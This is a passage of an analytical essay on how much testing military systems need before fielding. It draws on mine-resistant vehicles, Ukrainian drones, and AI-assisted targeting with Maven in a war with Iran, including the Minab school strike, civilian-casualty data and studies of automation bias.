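
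Marines in Iraq urgently needed protection from roadside bombs, and in February 2005 they asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles. The Pentagon didn't make such vehicles its top priority until May 2007, under Defense Secretary Robert Gates. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2008 that Marine Corps officials had not acted promptly on the request. The case is good evidence that delay can kill soldiers, but officials' priorities caused the delay rather than testing.

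Testers set off explosives against sample vehicles while factories were already building more, and the Pentagon dropped some designs that did badly. Troops still received vehicles with other faults, including a tendency to roll over on weak roads. Gates credited the vehicles with saving thousands of lives. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan disputed this in 2012, finding that the vehicles protected troops no better than medium-armoured ones, which cost about a third as much.

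Ukraine's drone makers change radios and software within weeks, and sometimes faster, as Russia finds new ways to jam them. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones didn't reach their targets, but that drones still did 60 to 70 per cent of the damage to Russian equipment. A weapon that usually fails can therefore be worth fielding if it is cheap and its failures seldom hurt anyone on the user's side. Peacetime development is a poor substitute for this experience. According to The Wall Street Journal, Ukrainian forces stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 after some crashed or missed their targets.

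Iron Dome, the vehicles and the drones all went to people under enemy attack, who soon saw whether they worked. The harm from a fault was limited. A rocket that Iron Dome misses would have landed anyway, whereas a Patriot that misidentifies a jet and shoots it down causes deaths that would not otherwise have happened. Continuous testing works well under these conditions, but the homeland interceptors have had no wartime feedback. All three successes were also tested, either on a range or in daily combat, so they support approving systems faster and testing them during production more than they support fielding them without tests.

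On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding 35. The Associated Press article *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* describes sworn statements in which soldiers said they had asked for a counter-drone system before the attack. One said the Army had replied that such a system was "not a priority" for the site. Faster fielding might have produced enough systems for every site, but there is no sign in the statements that unfinished tests kept one from the port.

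### The first day of the war with Iran

The campaign against Iran is the largest known use of AI in American targeting. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and included Anthropic's language model, Claude. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the military used the system to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that defence officials claimed more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours.

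"Generate" may overstate what the software did. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says that on the first day American forces worked from Central Command's long-standing target list, so AI probably did more to rank and prepare known targets than to discover new ones. IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* reports that over 4,000 of the campaign's targets emerged during the fighting, so AI may have had a larger part in finding targets later.

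The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war. That count measures the speed and volume of the strikes, but it doesn't show how many hit the wrong building or how often AI helped planners avoid such a mistake.

### The school at Minab

On the first day, 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They described a series of missed chances to prevent the strike:

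- Builders had apparently walled the school off from the base by 2017, and commercial satellite images showed the change, but the military still classified the site as a Guard facility.
- An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
- The administration demanded an overwhelming first strike, which left planners less time to finalize targets.
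- Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the site.
- Some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

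*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a different account in March. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the human analysts who had compiled the target list and missed changes in satellite images. They thought AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new images and a simple internet search would have found the school.

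In both accounts, the main error was that people had left a wrong entry in a database. They differ on whether staff also trusted Maven to catch it. Bloomberg's sources took part in the inquiry, so they are better placed to know, but nobody outside the government can check their claims against the unpublished report. Neither account shows that AI mistook the school for a military building. On the evidence so far, AI contributed by giving some people false confidence in the data and letting planners work faster than they could check.

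Operational testing is meant to expose gaps between what users expect of a system and what it does. Testers could have put some out-of-date targets into Maven and checked whether analysts noticed, but it is unclear whether anyone ran such a test before the war. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues for evaluating systems under the conditions in which people use them.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-checks the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that earlier testing could have led to a useful safeguard. But correcting the database, giving planners more time or asking the civilian-protection team to review the target might also have saved the school, and none of these required a better-tested AI system. Limited testing plausibly contributed to the disaster, but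 it has not been shown to have caused it.

The haste on that day also came from a plan to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, not from competition with China. Rivalry with China might have affected how quickly the Pentagon adopted Maven the year before, but the officials don't make that connection in their account.

United Nations investigators reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. Their report covers Minab and a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They said the failure to verify the Minab target "went beyond negligence". This finding concerns the duty to check a target, which the military has whether or not it uses AI.

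### Maven's earlier strikes

American forces had used parts of Maven for years before the war with Iran. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike near Barisha, Syria, in October 2019, during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim.

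If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people wrongly treated it as a threat. A test that scored only whether the model found vehicles would have counted this as a success.

Shabibi worked with Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, to compare American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's image-recognition models arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures.

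| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, but each strike also became somewhat deadlier for civilians. AI may not be the reason, because shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the limits on strikes there. The Pentagon also rarely reveals which strikes used AI. The figures therefore don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, but they don't prove that it made them more dangerous either.

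### How often models are wrong, and how often people notice

In HalluLens, a 2025 test of how often language models make things up, some models invented answers to as many as 94 per cent of questions about things that don't exist, according to Kane and Chaudhry. This matters for intelligence work because an analyst may ask about a unit or building that isn't there. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI showed several models satellite photographs of the Minab site, and the worst performer marked the school as a military target in 69 per cent of trials (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*). The result doesn't show that any of the models contributed to the strike.

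Human review reduces harm only if reviewers catch the system's mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and then decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. The volunteers were not soldiers and nobody's life was at stake, so trained officers might resist bad advice better.

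Training didn't remove automation bias in doctors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six cases each to 44 doctors who had all taken a course in using AI. Half received AI advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and the other half received advice without those errors. The group with the faulty advice scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The study is small and medical, but doctors, like targeting officers, are professionals who can overrule the machine.

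Speed makes proper review harder. When Anthropic tested its models on intelligence-targeting tasks, the median set of documents ran to about 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours to read. Its Claude Mythos Preview model produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes. The company calls the results suggestive and doesn't claim they measure performance in realistic settings. But if they are roughly right, a reviewer must either give up most of the time the model saved to read all the evidence or trust the model's assessment without doing so. Reading that much for each of 1,000 targets would take 2,500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for more than 200 people.

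### Secret failures and advertised successes

The public record is a biased sample of how these systems perform. Officials announced within days how many targets Maven had helped them strike, but searches up to early December found no release of the Pentagon's report on Minab. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria is still classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The Army has not published its review of the Kuwait attack, which runs to nearly 400 pages, and CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes the copy its reporters saw as heavily redacted.

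Secrecy probably makes hurried systems look better than they are. Another bias favours caution, because a missile strike on a school leaves physical evidence and named victims, but when a useful system arrives a year late, nobody can confidently say which deaths the delay caused. The mine-resistant vehicles are unusual because the Marines had requested them in writing, which gave the inspector general a date from which to measure the delay.

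Congress may force some disclosure. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months, but in October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing. The 30 days would not begin until the report was finished.
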